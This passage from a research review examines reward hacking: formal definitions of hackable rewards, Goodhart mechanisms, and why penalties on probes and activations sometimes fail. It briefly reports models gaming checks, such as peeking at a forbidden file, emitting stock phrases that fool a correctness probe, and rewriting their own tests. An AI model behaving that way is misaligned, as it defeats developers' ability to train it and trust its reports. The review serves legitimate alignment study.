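| A representation of tweets without the author's race | An adversary's failure to predict race | A code that the adversary missed and a new classifier could partly read | Partly |
| Fewer false claims | Probe scores from a frozen copy | Corrections and retractions, including of true claims | Mostly |
| Correct arithmetic | Score of a correctness probe | Stock phrases | No |
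| Solving puzzles without opening a forbidden file | Probe score subtracted from the reward | Honest solving, sometimes with a ruined probe | Yes |
| Learning preferences without sycophancy | Reliance on a sycophancy direction | Normal gains with little added sycophancy | Yes |
| Learning a skill without a trait in the same examples | None (an instruction supplied the trait) | The skill, with the trait under some prompts | Mostly |

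Few of the cases in this table are total failures. More often, training produced some of the target behaviour along with something the developer did not want. The proportion of each outcome means little, because researchers designed some of these experiments to show a failure and others to demonstrate a method they had invented.

### When two rewards can disagree

Reward hacking is possible only if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues made this into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected total rewards of a policy under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

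J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises one reward while lowering the other.

Two kinds of reward pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. In the first, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, as with a task reward with and without a potential-based addition. In the second, one reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same total, so the agent learns nothing from it. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable.

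In their example, a person values a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean, it has eight policies, and the rewards are not hackable because no switch between two policies raises the robot's reward while making the result worse for the person. If the reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, though the person would prefer the two rooms.

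The safe version stops being safe if the robot can also act at random. Here are three policies for the reward that counts the attic and the bedroom:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin and clean only the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the kitchen and attic policies are the only options, a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward. But switching from the kitchen policy to the coin policy raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

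Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can vary freely, any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent are hackable, so some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. The proof requires the set of policies to include at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, meets this condition.

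The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted and the rewards as weights. Policies with the same expected reward therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions are not equivalent, their surfaces either cross or are parallel with the rewards increasing in opposite directions, so some small change to the policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

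For any reward and any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. Gradually turning the first reward into its opposite produces one. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so the reward at the first tie has not yet reversed any ranking. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not make such a reward possible, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

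A network trained by policy gradient samples its actions and changes in small steps, so a finite list describes it poorly. The general theorem does not strictly cover it either, because the network may be unable to make every small change the proof requires.

### Why possible does not mean likely

The definition of hackability includes disagreements between the proxy and the true reward that training would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change would score badly on the agent's proxy and well on the true reward, which makes the rewards hackable, but nobody needs to worry that the agent will start with that policy and then get worse. They state that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found that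 optimising them led to hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this notion of an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a useful definition of hacking should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level of true reward below which a policy counts as hacking. By that standard, a policy that falls a little short of the best true reward need not count.

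The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on an agent's states and actions. Two networks that always produce the same outputs reach the same states and take the same actions equally often, so they receive the same reward even if only one has readable neurons. The theorem therefore applies to the bicycle and the boat, but not directly to penalties on activations.

### How a proxy comes apart from its target

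Goodhart's law describes the same problem less formally. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided it into four mechanisms, which several later papers summarise.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is only loosely related to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably good, but usually not the best. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range where the relationship between proxy and goal held. The frozen-copy reward for harmless answers may be an example, because acceptable answers had low scores at first, but after much more training, long moralising passages did too.

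Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. The reward that led a model to repeat itself failed in this way. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the proxy. The 2022 paper describes its own models as too weak for this. Coding models that rewrite their own tests now come closer, but most of the cases in the table can be explained without an adversary.

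*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which optimising a measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, that is, on the tail of the distribution of their difference. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that earlier proofs compare this tail with the tail of the goal itself.

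Suppose 1,000 answers have a true quality between 0 and 10, and a scorer is never wrong by more than 1 point. The answer with the highest score is then within 2 points of the best. If the scorer also gives one terrible answer an extra 100 points, that answer gets the highest score, although the average error has risen by only about 0.1. A probe can also be accurate on ordinary text and still be a bad reward. Limits on the reward help because they cut off the largest errors. The reward for reflective words and the probe reward for corrections both had an upper limit.

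### Whether the task still rewards the unwanted behaviour

If a developer blocks something that helps with the task, training still favours rebuilding it, as in the linear network that Fel and colleagues analysed. Their Waterbirds experiment shows a similar process. When they updated the penalty to follow the background's new direction, the network's reliance on that direction fell sharply, but the reliance could grow again if they waited too long before the next update.

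Each update partly causes this regrowth by removing information that was helping the network label the birds. The regrowth slows as the network learns to label them without the background. In the linear case, it stops once the remaining errors no longer correlate with the blocked input.

This explanation also fits inoculation prompting, which reduces the training pressure on the weights to produce the trait. It fits adversarial removal badly, because an author's race was not obviously useful for predicting emojis, but the network still encoded some information about it. The explanation also fails for the bicycle's circles and the stock phrases, which were useless for the task but rewarded by the proxy.

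### Whether the intended solution is easy to reach

In the Countdown puzzles, opening the forbidden file still gave the right answer, so it still earned the task reward. The penalty worked anyway, probably because an honest solution earned as much and was easy to learn. Wong and colleagues give more direct evidence that ease of learning matters, because they found less hacking when they added easier coding problems and kept the loophole. DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation, since rewarding correct answers worked with a very large base model but not in early experiments with much smaller ones.

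Feature absorption is the clearest exception. The autoencoder could represent the concepts separately, but this was of little use because the absorbed solution, though worse, had a lower loss. Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, which started from a fairly capable model, is another exception.

### How detailed a signal training gets

When gradients pass through a probe, training receives a slope for each of the thousands of numbers in a layer's activations, on every token. With a detached score, it receives only a measure of how good the text was. This difference explains much of what happened to the probes, including the one that training ruined in Countdown.

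This explanation accounts less well for the models' behaviour. Simple numerical rewards produced the alternative solutions in the bicycle and boat cases, and in the model that learned stock phrases. By contrast, the penalties that worked against sycophancy and on Waterbirds sent detailed gradients into the network. Wong and colleagues' results also fit this explanation poorly, because the representation drifted even with a detached score.

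A training signal can also be detailed about the text without being detailed about the activations. In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy to score each token by the harm that followed it. Training on these scores reduced Mistral's harmfulness much further than training on pairs of whole answers ranked by a text grader, which lowered it only to 0.25. Both methods left the original probe almost as accurate as before, which suggests that detailed feedback on the text need not make the probe less accurate.

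### How much of the target the proxy covers

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking wherever a score leaves out much of what people care about. They use the term "survivor features" for superficial traits, such as length and polite formatting, that still affect the score after everything else has dropped out. If such a trait is easier to produce than real quality, training produces more of the trait. The reward for messages in Diplomacy is an extreme case because it did not depend on their content at all. At the other extreme, DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language worked, and it measured almost all of the behaviour it was meant to produce.

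Several cases between these extremes fit this pattern badly. The number of reflective words captures very little of what makes reasoning careful, but a capped reward for them helped preserve accuracy. The correctness probe failed as a reward despite its high accuracy. In Countdown, one version of the penalty nearly eliminated peeking, even though it used a direction that Fel and colleagues had estimated from artificial solutions to software tasks, without any examples of the puzzle.

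If covering the target means that no alternative solution scores well, the explanation is true by definition and cannot be used to predict anything. To make a prediction, a developer has to measure coverage before training, on the kinds of solution that training could reach. Testing the correctness probe on ordinary answers did not do this, because few of those answers were full of stock phrases.

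The explanations depend on one another. Coverage determines which alternative solutions would score well, while the starting model and the training signal affect which of those solutions training can find. Few experiments have changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we cannot tell from these cases which matters most.

### The argument for training a skill directly

In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue for more direct training. They say neural networks have often seemed incapable of a skill because researchers trained them on something else and hoped the skill would emerge. Such training gives a network no incentive to improve the skill and little opportunity to practise it. Their solution is metalearning, which trains a network on many short learning problems so that it becomes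 better at learning.

One of Irie and Lake's examples is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A common remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered for the old skill. Irie and Lake consider this too indirect, because the developer wants the network to remember the skill, not to preserve particular weights.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, instead trained a network on remembering. The network changes some of its own weights as it reads examples. In training, it reads examples of task A and then of task B, and the loss has three terms:

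− log p(A, after reading A) − log p(B, after reading both) − log p(A, after reading both)

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label for a new image from the task. The last term penalises forgetting. Without it, the network's accuracy on task A after task B fell to about 20 percent, which is chance for five classes.

The method was then tested on handwritten digits. The network was trained in five stages, on two of the ten digits at a time, and afterwards had to tell all ten apart without being shown the earlier examples again.

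| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.5–19.7% |
| Four penalties that protect old weights or behaviour | 19.5–19.8% |
| An earlier metalearning method | 79.0% |
| Metalearning with the term for forgetting | 84.3% |

A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20 percent, so the four penalties barely helped here. The final model had been trained on sequences of five tasks, using characters from other alphabets. The method does less well on harder images. It scored 68.3 percent on a reduced version of one benchmark, while two methods built on pretrained models had scored 83.9 and 86.5 percent on the full version.

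Practice also helps mainly with problems like those practised. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network to use new words in new combinations by changing what the words meant from one exercise to the next. On a test of using "jump" in new commands after one example, its error rate was 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for the same kind of network without this training. But it got every answer wrong when the answers were longer than any in training.

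These results are strong evidence that direct training can work when the developer can test the desired skill itself. They are less useful for curiosity or readable neurons, because nobody can write down the correct output for those. Irie and Lake acknowledge that their framework may not cover every kind of behaviour, and give AI safety and alignment as an uncertain case.

They point out that internet text already contains many step-by-step solutions, so a language model gets practice at reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. R1-Zero therefore doesn't necessarily contradict them, even though it developed longer reasoning without a reward for reflection. Yeo and colleagues found material similar to these step-by-step solutions in mathematical forum threads.

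### A difference of degree

Irie and colleagues' method counts as direct optimisation because its loss contains a term for forgetting. The same formula also counts as incentive shaping, because the network practises on sequences in which doing well depends on remembering. More generally, a developer can call any objective of the form R + λω a new task.

Testing the network on the old task rewards remembering directly, whereas protecting old weights rewards only one possible way of remembering. Similarly, penalising the résumé screener's reliance on gender is closer to the target than penalising the expression of gender.

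The cases may also differ in kind in whether training can alter the measurement. A record of which files a model opened stays accurate however the model's activations change, while a probe on those activations may become inaccurate. But a probe on a frozen copy of the model falls between the two, because training can change the text the copy reads but not how the probe scores a given text.

Incentive shaping does not always work better, either. Fel and colleagues trained a model on preference data in which a language model judge had found sycophancy in fewer than 1 percent of the replies, and more often in the rejected replies than in the chosen ones. Filtering the data and adding instructions both failed, while a penalty on the internal direction worked.

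Direct optimisation and incentive shaping therefore differ only in degree. The distinction is still useful for describing where a developer intervenes, but not for predicting the result. To predict the result, a developer has to know which other solutions the new objective would reward and whether training is likely to find them.
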